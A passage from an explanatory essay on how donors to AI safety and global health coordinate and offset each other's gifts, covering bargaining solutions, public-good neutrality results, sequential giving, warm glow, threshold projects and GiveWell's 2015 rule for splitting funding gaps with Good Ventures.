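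Donors can also guess wrong when they agree about everything. Two donors with $10,000 each might equally like two charities, each of which can use only $10,000. If both donors choose at random, there is a 50% chance that they choose the same charity.

In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) tested in a laboratory how people handle such choices. Participants could contribute to projects that paid out only if total contributions reached a threshold, and they lost whatever they had given to a project that fell short. When there were four similar projects instead of one, participants contributed less in total and coordinated less often. The problem disappeared when one of the four clearly offered a higher payoff. Highlighting one of four identical projects on the screen seemed to help a little. When each participant could afford to fund a whole project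 alone, total contributions were no higher and possibly lower.

This suggests that AI safety donors can coordinate more easily when most of them agree on which project is best. But the participants had no private second choices to save their money for. A and B can agree on the best project and still not know which of them should pay for it.

#### Private information

A donor may not know how much the other wants the project. Suppose each knows its own t, but only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. In an equilibrium that Menezes and colleagues derive for this kind of game, a donor pays the whole cost if its t is above a threshold T, and otherwise gives nothing.

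A donor exactly at the threshold must be indifferent. Paying brings a net gain of T − 1, because the money would have been worth 1 elsewhere. Holding back brings T multiplied by the chance that the other donor pays, which is 1 − T/4. Setting these equal gives

T − 1 = T(1 − T/4), so T = 2

Two donors with a t of 1.8 would each have funded the project alone, but here neither does. Each donor has a 50% chance of being below the threshold, so the project gets nothing a quarter of the time. In three quarters of those cases, at least one donor valued the project enough to fund it alone. In another quarter of all cases, both donors pay the full cost and half the money is wasted. The game has other equilibria, so these numbers are only illustrative.

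Conditional offers can help. Suppose a project costs 1.5, and each donor values it at either 1 or 0 with equal probability. If donors get their money back when the total falls short, one who values the project can safely pledge 0.75, and the project goes ahead whenever both want it. Without refunds, that donor would be paying 0.75 for a 50% chance of something worth 1, and Menezes and colleagues find that neither donor gives anything. Tallinn's conditional offer to Lightcone Commons resembled a refundable pledge.

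The size of the funding gap may also be uncertain. GiveWell and its donor disagreed by $2 million about how much the deworming charity could use. In Nitzan and Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990), contributors must decide how much to give before they know the project's cost, and they often give too little in every equilibrium. Some kinds of uncertainty cause this even when the uncertainty is very small.

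#### Waiting

If the work is urgent, donors who wait for each other to fund it lose some of its value. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) analyses who gives in first when everyone wants a job done but would rather someone else did it.

Suppose the project would help regulators write rules due in ten months, and its value falls steadily to zero over that time. A's t starts at 2.5 and falls by 0.25 a month, so it stays above the cost of 1 until month six. B's t starts at 2 and falls by 0.2 a month, so it stays above the cost only until month five. After month five, A knows that B will never pay, so A pays. Just before month five, B knows this and would rather wait a few days for A to pay. A can predict that too, so A gains nothing by waiting and pays at the start.

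Bilodeau and Slivinski show that this holds more generally. Other things being equal, the person who acts is the one who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is most impatient, or will benefit for longest, and they act immediately. This result requires everyone to know everyone else's preferences. Bilodeau and Slivinski contrast it with an earlier model by Bliss and Nalebuff, in which people know only their own costs and those with higher costs wait longer. If A and B don't know which of them is keener, they may find out only by waiting to see who funds the project first, in which case it starts late.

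### Dividing the cost by bargaining

A and B could avoid all this by agreeing on shares. In *Donor coordination under simplifying assumptions*, Cotton-Barratt and Leather (2016) work out what the shares should be using a standard theory of bargaining from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash listed conditions that a reasonable bargain between two equally skilled people should meet. For example, there should be no other available bargain that both would prefer. He proved that only one outcome meets all the conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Each party's gain is how much better off it is than it would be if they failed to agree (the *disagreement point*).

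Suppose that without an agreement both donors fund their second choices, so each gets 1. With an agreement, A pays x and B pays 1 − x. A then gets tA + (1 − x), a gain of tA − x. B gets tB + x, a gain of tB − 1 + x. The solution maximises

(tA − x)(tB − 1 + x)

The slope of this product with respect to x is (tA − x) − (tB − 1 + x). Setting it to zero gives

x = (1 + tA − tB) / 2

With tA = 2.5 and tB = 2, x is 0.75, so A pays $750,000 and B pays $250,000. If the two donors are equally keen, each pays half, as Karnofsky proposed.

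At the maximum, both donors gain the same amount, here 1.75. The project is worth more to A, so A has to pay more for the gains to be equal. Nash found that both sides also end up with the same profit when they bargain with money.

Cotton-Barratt and Leather define t slightly more generally, because a donor may see some value in the other's second choice. Suppose A values a dollar at 10 in the shared project, 6 in its own second choice and 2 in B's. Then tA is (10 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 2. If A valued B's second choice at 5, tA would be (10 − 5) / (6 − 5), or 5. A should then pay a larger share, because A loses little when B has the money left over. This matters in AI safety, where funders often support similar work.

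The result also depends on budgets. In Cotton-Barratt and Leather's solution, each donor first fills whatever part of the gap the other can't afford, and they split only the remainder by the formula. If B had only $400,000, A would first pay $600,000. A would then pay 75% of the remaining $400,000, bringing its total to $900,000, and B would pay the other $100,000.

#### What happens if the donors fail to agree

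If tA is 3.5 and tB is 2, the formula gives x = 1.25, so A would have to fill the whole gap and also give $250,000 to B's second choice. Cotton-Barratt and Leather instead limit A's share to 100%. They point out that A would do better to fund the project alone, so it seems unreasonable to assume that a failed negotiation leaves the project unfunded.

The same doubt applies to less extreme cases, because A and B would each fund the project alone whenever tA and tB are above 1. Nash's paper covered only cases where neither party can affect the other without its consent, but a donor who fills the gap benefits the other donor even without an agreement. The shares depend heavily on what is assumed to happen if the donors don't agree. The table uses tA = 2.5 and tB = 2.

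| If the donors fail to agree | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither funds the project** | 75% | 25% |
| **Both choose at random, as above** | 50% | 50% |
| **A funds it alone** | 100% | 0% |
| **B funds it alone** | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the donors would get 2.5 and 2 without an agreement, so their gains from agreeing are 1 − x and x. The product of these gains, x(1 − x), is largest when x is one half, whatever tA and tB are. In the last two rows, one donor already gets the project for free and has no reason to accept any other deal. A donor who can convince the other that it will never pay therefore has the advantage.

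Cotton-Barratt and Leather describe their work as preliminary, and it came mostly from one week of an internship. It covers only the case of two donors who agree on the size of the gap.

#### The incentive to understate enthusiasm

Donors can't observe each other's t, so each has to rely on what the other claims. If A claims a tA of 2 instead of 2.5, its share falls from 75% to 50%. B can respond by claiming 1.5, which puts A's share back to 75%. If both keep lowering their claims until they say they are barely interested, with a t just above 1, they each pay half. If either goes below 1, it is claiming to prefer its second choice, and the deal may collapse.

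*Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining solution based only on the parties' preferences and the disagreement point is vulnerable to lying. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, models people who misstate their preferences when bargaining over how much of a public good to produce and how to share the cost. Under some conditions, there are equilibria in which they still produce an efficient amount and each pays in line with what the good is really worth to them, but Kıbrıs also gives examples in which the outcome is inefficient.

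In GiveWell's case, the dispute was over how much the charity should raise, and a donor could gain by overstating its ideal total. When the funding gap is fixed and the dispute is over who pays, a donor gains instead by understating its interest in the project. Organizers of shared funding rounds who ask funders how much they value each project have to deal with both incentives.

Equal shares are less sensitive to such claims, because nobody has to say how keen they are. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the economist discusses this as the *1/n rule*, under which n people who share a goal and can't coordinate each do 1/n of the work. The rule is appealing because the group meets its goal exactly if everyone follows it. Ali knew of no theoretical work on GiveWell's coordination problem. He explained that economists designing procedures for groups mostly worry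 about private information and assume that the designer can suggest how everyone should behave.

For two donors of similar size, an even split is probably the best starting point. The argument for having the keener donor pay more depends on a disagreement point that is hard to defend and on numbers that both donors have a reason to misstate.

### Funding what the largest funder neglects

A donor can also avoid the dilemma by leaving the project they both favour to the other funder. Ariel Simnegar recommends something like this in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*. Open Phil is now called Coefficient Giving.

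Simnegar's argument starts with an investor who wants a portfolio of 70% stocks and 30% bonds. The investor is one of ten people who each manage $1 million and share the combined returns equally. If the other nine have put everything into stocks, the investor should put the whole $1 million into bonds, because that brings the combined portfolio closest to 70/30. Similarly, donors who care about the total effect of everyone's giving should look at how the largest funders divide their money, and give to whatever is most underfunded compared with the split they would choose themselves. Simnegar therefore recommends giving only to animal welfare, despite wanting the largest share of effective altruism's money to go to work on the long-term future.

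In the comments, one reader agreed with part of the argument but called it uncooperative, because if everyone reasons this way, each donor does better by keeping its plans secret, and large funders might stop publishing their grants. The reader also gave an example with 100 fund managers, half of whom want only stocks and half an equal mix of stocks and bonds. If they all invest according to their own views, the total is 75% stocks and 25% bonds, a fair compromise if both groups are equally likely to be right. If the second group follows Simnegar's advice and buys only bonds, the total is 50% of each, which is exactly the mix that group wants.

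Simnegar accepted that secrecy and late giving would be awful norms, but replied that they follow from applying game theory to donations in general. A donor who cares only about avoiding funging also has reason to say nothing and give last. Simnegar concluded that donors should use both ideas without taking them to the extreme. He also warned that a donor who ignores what others are doing may end up with less influence than is fair if the others don't do the same.

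This reply is reasonable, but the advice still depends on who decides last. Suppose a large funder has $90 million and wants 80% of all money to go to technical research and 20% to policy. A donor with $10 million wants an even split, so it gives everything to policy. If the large funder has already committed $72 million to research and $18 million to policy, policy ends up with 28% of the total. If the large funder decides afterwards, it gives $80 million to research and $10 million to policy, so the total is split 80/20 despite the donor's choice.

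Another problem is that the large funder may have neglected something because it looked closely and wasn't impressed. Simnegar conceded in the comments that Open Phil's full-time staff are usually better placed than outsiders to judge small organisations, and suggested that donors who share its aims could add to its existing grants. But funging is most likely for those projects. Another commenter pointed out that percentages can mislead, because the effect of a further dollar depends on a cause's total existing funding, and a small share of a large budget may be enough to fill the gap.

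The objection about secrecy is much weaker when the large funder wants others to step in. The reader who raised it made an exception for areas that Good Ventures had left because it wanted to choose its battles. Moskovitz had said of these, "I'm explicitly pro-funding by others." Coefficient Giving has made a similar invitation in AI safety, giving the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. A donor who supports such a group isn't trying to outmanoeuvre anyone, and can expect a low φ without hiding the gift.

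Other gaps are mistakes that the large funder later corrects. Coefficient has said it was slow to recognise how much advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research, and was glad AISTOF was already funding some of this work. Coefficient then increased its own technical funding in 2025. A donor who chooses projects because Coefficient neglects them therefore has to check regularly whether it still does.

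## Giving as a public-good game

The project that donors A and B both wanted had a fixed funding gap, and money beyond it was worth nothing. A whole research field rarely has such a clear limit. Another $10 million for AI safety would usually buy something useful, though less than the previous $10 million. Economists have a standard model for this kind of giving. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved the model's most surprising result, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended it.

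Each of n funders has a budget m. A funder gives part of it, g, to a public good that all of them value, and spends the rest, x, on something that only it values. Economists call x private consumption, but for a foundation it could be another charitable cause, or AI safety projects that the other funders don't value. G is the total given to the public good. (G and n had different meanings in the earlier formula for the value of a gift.) All the funders decide at the same time, and each chooses its best response to what the others give.

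### How much the funders give

To get numbers out of the model, suppose that the value to each funder is

ln G + ln x

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the money in either use then always adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish. An extra dollar is worth 1/G in the shared work and 1/x in the funder's own cause. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, work through an equivalent example.

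A funder keeps moving money to the use where a dollar does more, and stops when x = G. If the other funders together give h, then G is g + h and x is m − g, so the funder's best response is

g = (m − h) / 2

In equilibrium every funder's x equals G. Adding up all the budgets gives nm = G + nG, so

G = nm / (n + 1)

If the funders decided jointly, they would count what a dollar of shared work is worth to all of them, which is n/G. Setting this equal to 1/x gives G = nx, and half of all the money goes to the shared work:

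G = nm / 2

The table shows both results when each funder has $10 million.

| Funders | Total money, $ million | Given in equilibrium | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **2** | 20 | 6.67 | 10 |
| **10** | 100 | 9.09 | 50 |

Ten funders have five times as much money as two, but together they give only 36% more. The total stays below $10 million however many funders join, because the existing funders cut their gifts each time another joins. The funders give less than they would if they decided jointly, which economists call *under-provision*. All ten would be better off if each gave $5 million. But if nine did, the tenth would do best to give nothing, because it would already benefit from $45 million of shared work.

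### The offset rate for an outside gift

Now suppose that a donor outside the group gives d to the shared work. Each funder still wants x = G, and the funders' own gifts now add up to G − d. So nm = (G − d) + nG, which gives

G = (nm + d) / (n + 1)

The total rises by only d/(n + 1), and the offset rate φ is n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 with two funders and 0.91 with ten.

With two funders, an outside gift of $3 million raises the total for the shared work from $6.67 million to $7.67 million, because each funder cuts its own gift by $1 million and spends that money on its own cause. Cutting by $1.5 million each would offset the whole gift, but it would leave each funder's own cause with $8.17 million and the shared work with $6.67 million, and a dollar would then do more in the shared work. With ten funders, the same gift raises the total by about $270,000.

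The formula holds only until the funders have nothing left to withdraw, which happens here when the outside gift reaches m, or $10 million. Every dollar beyond that adds to the total in full. A $15 million gift to work that two funders support therefore has an average offset rate of 0.44.

How many funders there are is only part of the story. What matters too is each funder's *marginal propensity to contribute*, the share of an extra dollar that it would put into the shared work if it were deciding alone. Call this share b. In the example b is 0.5 for everyone. Cornes and Hartley show that the share of new money that stays with the shared work is, in general,

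1 / (1 + sum of (1/b − 1) over all the funders who give)

If two funders have b values of 0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 1 + 9 = 10, so one eleventh of an outside gift stays. Ten funders who would each put half of any extra money into the shared work would offset the same share of the gift. The share that stays is always smaller than the lowest b in the group, so one funder with a low b is enough to make φ high.

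### The neutrality result

In the two-funder example, A and B each give $3.33 million. If $3 million moves from A's budget to B's, A has $7 million and B has $13 million. A then gives $0.33 million and B gives $6.33 million, so the total is still $6.67 million. Each funder also still spends $6.67 million on its own causes, even though B now has almost twice as much money as A.

This is the *neutrality result*. Moving money between contributors to a public good changes neither its total supply nor what each contributor spends on other things, under these conditions:

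- Every funder that gains or loses money gives to the good both before and after, so nobody loses more than it was giving.
- A dollar buys the same amount of the good whoever gives it.
- Funders care about the total and not about their own part in it.
- There is only one shared good, or else the contributors to different goods overlap.

The funders need not value the good equally. One can be far keener than another, and the result still holds.

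The proof is short. A funder that gives anything adjusts its gift until a dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. Once G is known, the funder's preferences therefore determine x, whatever its budget is. Write this as x(G), which can be a different function for each funder. Adding up the budgets gives

total money = G + sum of x(G) over all the funders who give

Only the sum of the individual budgets remains in the equation. If each funder would spend more on both uses when it had more money, the right-hand side rises with G, so only one value of G can solve the equation. Moving money between funders doesn't change the left-hand side, so G and every x stay the same, and each funder must change its gift by exactly the amount it gained or lost. A laboratory test, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, found that the total didn't change, although individual participants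 adjusted by less than the theory predicts.

The same reasoning applies when a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good. The contributors cut their gifts dollar for dollar, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in their review of this research, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. A pooled fund could have the same problem. If A and B each pay $2 million into a fund that spends everything on the shared work, each cuts its direct gift from $3.33 million to $1.33 million, and the total stays at $6.67 million. The offset rate is 1, compared with 0.67 for the outside gift, because the outside donor brought new money and the pooled fund holds only money that A and B already had. The pool raises the total once each funder's required payment exceeds what it was already giving. If each has to pay in $5 million, neither has a direct gift left to cut, and the total reaches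 the joint optimum of $10 million.

The result also fails for larger transfers between funders. If $5 million moves from A to B, A has $5 million left and stops giving. B has $15 million and gives half of it, so the total rises to $7.5 million. Reversing the transfer would make the budgets equal again and lower the total to $6.67 million. Making contributors' incomes more equal can therefore reduce the supply of a public good, which *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprises in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's paper.

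Neutrality can hold between funders who have no project in common. Suppose that one funder supports only research on the inner workings of AI models, another supports only policy research, and a third supports both. If $1 million moves from the first funder to the second, the third can shift $1 million from policy to the research on models, while the second spends its extra $1 million on policy. Both fields end up with what they had. Faias and colleagues report that this also works along longer chains, as long as the funders that link the fields continue to do so. With several goods, the model still determines how much each one receives, but no longer determines who pays for which.

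### Moving first

The analysis so far assumes that funders decide at the same time. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian 1990; journal version 1994) analyzes the case where one funder gives first and the other sees the gift before responding.

Suppose that A goes first, and both have $10 million. B will respond by giving (10 − g) / 2, where g is A's gift. Each dollar from A therefore reduces B's gift by 50 cents, and the total is (10 + g) / 2. The value to A is

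ln((10 + g) / 2) + ln(10 − g)

The slope of this expression is 1/(10 + g) − 1/(10 − g), which is zero when g is zero and negative for any larger gift. So A gives nothing and B gives $5 million. For any m, the total falls from 2m/3 to m/2.

| $ million | Shared work | A's own cause | B's own cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both decide at once** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| **A commits first** | 5 | 10 | 5 |

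When both decide at once, A takes B's gift as given and expects each dollar it gives to add a dollar to the shared work. If A leads, it knows that B will offset half of each dollar. Leading makes A better off and B much worse off. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, Ley (1996) proves geometrically that with two funders, whatever the particular numbers, the leader never gives more than it would if both decided at once, and the total is never higher.

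The total given can depend on which funder leads. Varian also studied a case in which every dollar a funder spends on its own cause is worth the same to it. If both funders decide at once, the keener one pays for all the shared work. Suppose the keener funder would give $10 million on its own and the other would give $5 million. If the keener funder leads, it gives nothing, and the total is $5 million. But if the other would give only $3 million alone, the keener funder does better to give the full $10 million, even as leader. If the value of the shared work is logarithmic in spending, the cut-off is 1/e, or about 37%, of what the keener funder would give alone. To get the most shared work, the less keen funder should therefore go first. Varian found that the less keen funder would also pay more than the keener one to go first, because it gains more from free-riding on a more generous funder.

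#### What the leader has to commit to

A can't gain the leader's advantage just by announcing that it will give nothing. Once B has given $5 million, A's best response is to give $2.5 million, and B can predict this. If A can still give after B has decided, B does best to give nothing and let A pay.

A therefore has to make it impossible for itself to add money later, and B has to know that A has done so. This is harder than committing to a large gift, which A can do by handing over the money. To rule out giving more later, a foundation might spend the rest of its budget elsewhere, or close its programme for the year under rules that its own staff can't change. A published plan is a weak commitment if the board can revise it next month.

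People may also be reluctant to commit early to a low gift. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009), a laboratory experiment, found that in one setting total contributions were lower when people gave in turn, but first movers gained less than predicted. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), participants could choose when to give, and they avoided the order in which the keener giver commits first to a low gift.

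#### What funders expect of each other

Funders' expectations about each other affect the total even when both decide at once. Suppose A and B each believe that every extra dollar they give will bring an extra dollar from the other. A dollar then seems to be worth 2/G in the shared work, both funders settle at x = G/2, and the total is $10 million, the joint optimum. If each instead believes that the other will withdraw 50 cents for every extra dollar it gives, the total is only $4 million, even less than when A leads.

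Faias and colleagues report that the neutrality result still holds under any fixed belief of this kind. They regard adding such beliefs to the model as arbitrary, and prefer to change its assumptions about what people want or the social rules they follow. One such rule is reciprocity, under which people feel obliged to give what they think they should if others do the same. If everyone agrees on that amount, the outcome can be efficient.

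### Funders who have stopped giving

The neutrality result covers only funders who give. Cornes and Hartley call the total at which a funder stops giving its *dropout value*. Suppose one large funder has $40 million and ten small ones have $10 million each, all with the same preferences as before. Each funder then gives only while G is below its own budget, so its dropout value equals its budget. The large funder would give $20 million alone, which is above the small funders' dropout value of $10 million, so they give nothing.

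Only active funders can offset a gift. Of the eleven funders here, only the large one reacts, so φ for an outside gift is 0.5. The effect of moving money now depends on which funders it moves between. Moving $4 million from one small funder to another leaves funding for the shared work unchanged. Moving it from a small funder to the large one raises that funding by $2 million, and moving it the other way lowers it by $2 million.

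The small funders would all gain if they acted together and each gave $1 million to the shared work. The large funder would offset half of the $10 million, and the total would rise from $20 million to $25 million. A funder is better off whenever G × x is higher, because ln G + ln x is the logarithm of that product. For each small funder, the product would rise from 20 × 10 = 200 to 25 × 9 = 225. The large funder would gain as well, since it would have $25 million for its own cause. But a small funder that gave $1 million by itself would raise the total by only $500,000, and its product would fall to 20.5 × 9 = 184.5, so none of them will start alone.

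In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) used the dropout effect to criticise the model. In the model, as the group grows, total giving rises past more people's dropout values, so the share who give shrinks towards zero. This doesn't happen with real charities that have millions of donors. Andreoni concluded that the model had little or no predictive power unless it included other motives for giving. His argument is about very large groups, so it is a weaker objection when the field has about a dozen main funders.

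### Funders who get different amounts for their money

Neutrality also requires that a dollar buys the same amount of the shared good no matter who spends it. If one funder chooses grants better than another, moving money to the better funder increases the amount of useful work. Ley notes that such differences are enough to break neutrality.

Cornes and Hartley found an odd consequence for a funder that is more efficient at producing shared work. Suppose four funders have $10 million each. In equilibrium, each gives $2 million to the shared work, for a total of $8 million, and spends its remaining $8 million on its own cause. Funder A then learns to get a dollar's worth of shared work for 80 cents. The table values the shared work at the old price.

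| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared work, total** | 8 | 8.5 |
| **A's part of the shared work** | 2 | 4 |
| **Each other funder's part** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Left for A's own cause** | 8 | 6.8 |
| **Left for each other funder's own cause** | 8 | 8.5 |

A now does much more of the shared work, and the others respond by doing less. The product of G and x falls from 64 to 57.8 for A and rises from 64 to about 72 for each of the others. A has improved its grantmaking but is worse off by its own standards. With only two funders, the same improvement would leave A slightly better off, so the result depends on having enough other funders who do less in response.

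### Warm glow

The most criticised assumption is that funders care only about the total. Bernheim (1986) concluded that it has "untenable implications". Under this assumption, almost any transfer or policy becomes neutral when contributors overlap enough. A later paper by Andreoni summarises these doubts and mentions Bernheim and Bagwell's argument that the theory predicts far more neutrality than anyone could believe.

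Andreoni's alternative is *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from giving itself. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models people who value both the total given and their own gift. Other people's gifts are then an imperfect substitute for their own, so they reduce their giving less when others give more. A foundation might have a similar motive if it wants credit for its grants, or if its staff want to keep running a programme they have built.

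To see how much difference this makes, return to two funders with $10 million each, and add half the logarithm of the funder's own gift to its value:

ln G + ln x + ½ ln g

With warm glow, each funder gives $5 million instead of $3.33 million. If an outside donor makes a small gift, the two funders together cut their own giving by a quarter of that amount, compared with two thirds without warm glow.

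The offset rate also falls as outside money grows. If outside donors have already given $20 million, A and B still give about $3.9 million each, and they withdraw only about 4 cents for each further outside dollar. Without warm glow, they would have stopped giving when the outside money reached $10 million. Because another dollar matters less to a field that already has plenty, A and B keep giving mostly for the warm glow, which they can't get from anyone else's money. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out that researchers therefore can't infer the strength of warm glow from a single measurement of how much giving is offset.

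Moving money between funders now also affects the total. Andreoni found that the total rises when money moves from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones, meaning those who care relatively more about the total. If a funder who gives mainly for the warm glow loses money, it will also spend less on its own cause, so its gift falls by less than the money it lost. A funder who cares only about the total adds nearly all the money it gains to its gift. Under the original assumptions, the two changes in giving would cancel exactly.

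### Projects that need a minimum sum

In the model so far, every dollar spent on shared work does some good. But some projects, such as a computing cluster for safety researchers, are worth nothing until they have enough money. Economists call these *threshold public goods*. The earlier two-person example from Menezes and colleagues had an equilibrium in which nobody gives. With more funders, there are many more equilibria.

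Suppose that ten funders have $10 million each and the cluster costs $20 million. Building it is worth ln 2 to each funder, as much as doubling the money in its own cause. Each would therefore pay up to $5 million, since $5 million for its own cause plus the cluster is worth as much as $10 million without it. Together they would pay up to $50 million, well above the $20 million cost, so the cluster is worth building.

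Any division of the $20 million is an equilibrium as long as no funder pays more than $5 million, just as any division of the funding gap was an equilibrium for the two donors. All ten giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no single funder would pay $20 million.

In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984), Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed a version in which each person gives either a fixed amount or nothing. If the fixed amount is $4 million, the cluster needs five of the ten funders. There are 252 ways to choose five funders out of ten, and each is an equilibrium. Every funder would rather be among the five who don't pay, and the model doesn't determine which five those are.

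Refundable pledges, which helped in the earlier two-donor example, also allow new equilibria in which the project fails. If each funder pledges $1 million and the total is $10 million short, no funder wants to fill the gap alone, and none gains by withdrawing a pledge that will be refunded anyway. Bagnoli and Lipman, in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), showed that these failures disappear under a stricter definition of equilibrium, which requires that pledges still make sense if other contributors might make small mistakes. Real funders may not reason that carefully.

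#### Outside gifts to a threshold project

The offset rate depends on what the other funders were going to do. If they were about to fund the cluster, an outside gift of $16 million only reduces what they pay, and φ is 1. If they were in the equilibrium where nobody gives, the same gift leaves a gap of $4 million. Any one of the ten would rather pay that than lose the cluster, so the gift brings in another $4 million and φ is −0.25.

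A smaller gift might not be enough. If the donor gives $10 million, the remaining gap is $10 million, and no single funder will pay more than $5 million. Several funders would have to give together, and it is still an equilibrium for none of them to give. The donor can rule out that outcome only by bringing the gap below what one funder would pay alone, which here means giving more than $15 million.

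The funders in these examples know each other's budgets. Barbieri and Malueg study contributors who know only their own, and find that an outside gift can then reduce other people's giving by less than the amount of the gift, by the same amount, or by more. In the last case, φ is above 1 and the project ends up with less money than it would have had without the gift.

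## How a large funder can respond to smaller donors

A foundation rich enough to fill a project's whole funding gap has to decide how its grant will depend on what others give. If there is only one other major donor, the two can agree on shares. But the foundation can't negotiate with thousands of individuals, so it needs a policy they can see in advance.

GiveWell had to recommend a policy in 2015, when Good Ventures asked how much to give to GiveWell's top charities, with possible amounts ranging from nothing to more than $100 million. Karnofsky compared three policies in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). He was also helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures that later became Coefficient Giving.

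### Three policies for one gap

Suppose a charity has a funding gap of $10 million. A foundation could fill it alone, and many small donors are also interested.

- Under *funging*, the foundation waits until the small donors have given and then pays whatever is left. Good Ventures could have done this by waiting until February, because individuals do most of their giving in December.
- Under *matching*, the foundation pays $1 for every $1 from the small donors.
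- Under *splitting*, the foundation decides on a fair share of the gap, here half, and pays that whatever the small donors do.

The last row of the table uses values from an earlier example, in which a dollar was worth 10 at the target and 6 in the foundation's next use.

| $ million, except the last two rows | Funging | Matching | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small donors give 2: foundation pays** | 8 | 2 | 5 |
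| **Gap left** | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **Small donors give 4: foundation pays** | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **Gap left** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Offset rate φ** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Value of a small donor's dollar** | 6 | 14 | 10 |

If the small donors give exactly $5 million, the foundation pays $5 million under all three policies and the gap closes. But the policies give donors different reasons to stay. Suppose a donor could instead support a project worth 8 per dollar that no other funder would pay for. This donor should leave under funging, because a dollar to the charity is then worth only 6, but should stay under splitting or matching. If all the small donors leave, the foundation has to pay the whole $10 million.

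Karnofsky worried that funging would lead other donors to avoid whatever Good Ventures liked. He expected most individuals wouldn't notice the problem unless someone pointed it out. But GiveWell wanted to be open about it, and didn't want to make recommendations that appealed only to people who misunderstood them.

Matching gives small donors the strongest reason to give, but it also lets them determine how much the foundation gives and to which charity. If they give little, so does the foundation, and if they prefer the weaker of two charities, the foundation funds that one too. In the example, the match also has to stop once the small donors have given $5 million. If they give $6 million, the foundation needs to give only $4 million, so the sixth million replaces foundation money, as it would under funging.

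Under splitting, the foundation may have to leave a gap that it thinks is worth filling. If the small donors give $4 million, the charity is $1 million short, and the foundation could easily pay. If donors expect it to do so, their gifts again funge with the foundation's. Like the leader in Varian's model, the foundation has to convince others that it won't add money later.

### The 2015 rule

GiveWell chose to split funding gaps with smaller donors, except for the most valuable ones. *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (GiveWell, 2015) divides each charity's needs into several gaps and ranks them, because a charity's first million dollars can do much more good than its twentieth.

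Two kinds of gap counted as "must-fund". *Capacity-relevant* money would help a charity develop, for example by letting it work in a new country. *Incentive* money ensured that every top charity received at least $1 million, so that other organisations would want to meet GiveWell's criteria. The remaining gaps were for *execution*, meaning more of a charity's usual work. GiveWell ranked these partly by how likely the charity was to need the money in the coming year.

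The rule used two totals. X was the sum of the must-fund gaps. Y was the sum of all the gaps that were clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and would also suit individual donors. Good Ventures would pay

the greater of X and Y / 2

The table lists the gaps that made up Y, in order of priority. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households, and the Deworm the World Initiative supports deworming programmes.

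| Gap | Size, $ million | Good Ventures' part |
|---|---|---|
| **Deworm the World, capacity** | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| **Against Malaria Foundation, capacity** | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **GiveDirectly, incentive** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, incentive** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **GiveDirectly, capacity** | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| **Deworm the World, execution** | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| **Against Malaria Foundation, execution** | 43.8 | 16.3 |
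| **Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, execution** | 4.9 | 0 |
| **Against Malaria Foundation, half of its next gap** | 12.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 88.8 | 44.4 |

The first five gaps add up to $24.9 million, which is X. GiveWell recommended half of Y, or $44.4 million. It would have recommended less if Good Ventures' grants for the year had exceeded 5% of its available capital, but they didn't.

GiveWell filled the best funding gaps first, going down the list until the $44.4 million ran out. It had also considered paying half of each charity's remaining gap. Filling the best gaps first changed what was left for other donors. GiveWell thought Deworm the World and the Against Malaria Foundation were equally strong, but Good Ventures had filled most of Deworm the World's gaps, so GiveWell ranked Deworm the World only third for individual donors.

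The Against Malaria Foundation came first because it still needed $27.5 million for work it was likely to do. GiveWell expected individuals to give about $15 million by the end of January, so all of their money would add to the charity's budget. About $29 million of Y would remain unfilled, and some of that might carry over into the next year's gaps.

#### Why half?

GiveWell chose the 50% figure by judgment rather than calculation, because it seemed a reasonable share for one committed, wealthy donor, with everyone else paying the other half. It was also a round number that clearly didn't come from a forecast of individual giving.

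Suppose GiveWell had instead set the share so that Good Ventures and the expected $15 million from individuals would together fill all of Y. Good Ventures would have paid $73.8 million, or 83% of Y. If GiveWell had then expected $20 million from individuals, it would have recommended that Good Ventures give $68.8 million. Good Ventures would have given a dollar less for every extra dollar GiveWell expected from individuals, which is funging based on a forecast.

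For the must-fund gaps, GiveWell thought that getting the money to the charities mattered more than good incentives. It also considered incentives less important when a project has no other likely supporters.

One reader pointed out that funging would do little harm if Good Ventures had committed a fixed total to well-rated charities over time, because any money it withdrew from one would go to a similar charity later. Another reader wanted Good Ventures to fill the top funding gaps completely and GiveWell to find different charities for the public to support, even if that list was harder to market.

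### Ali's assessment

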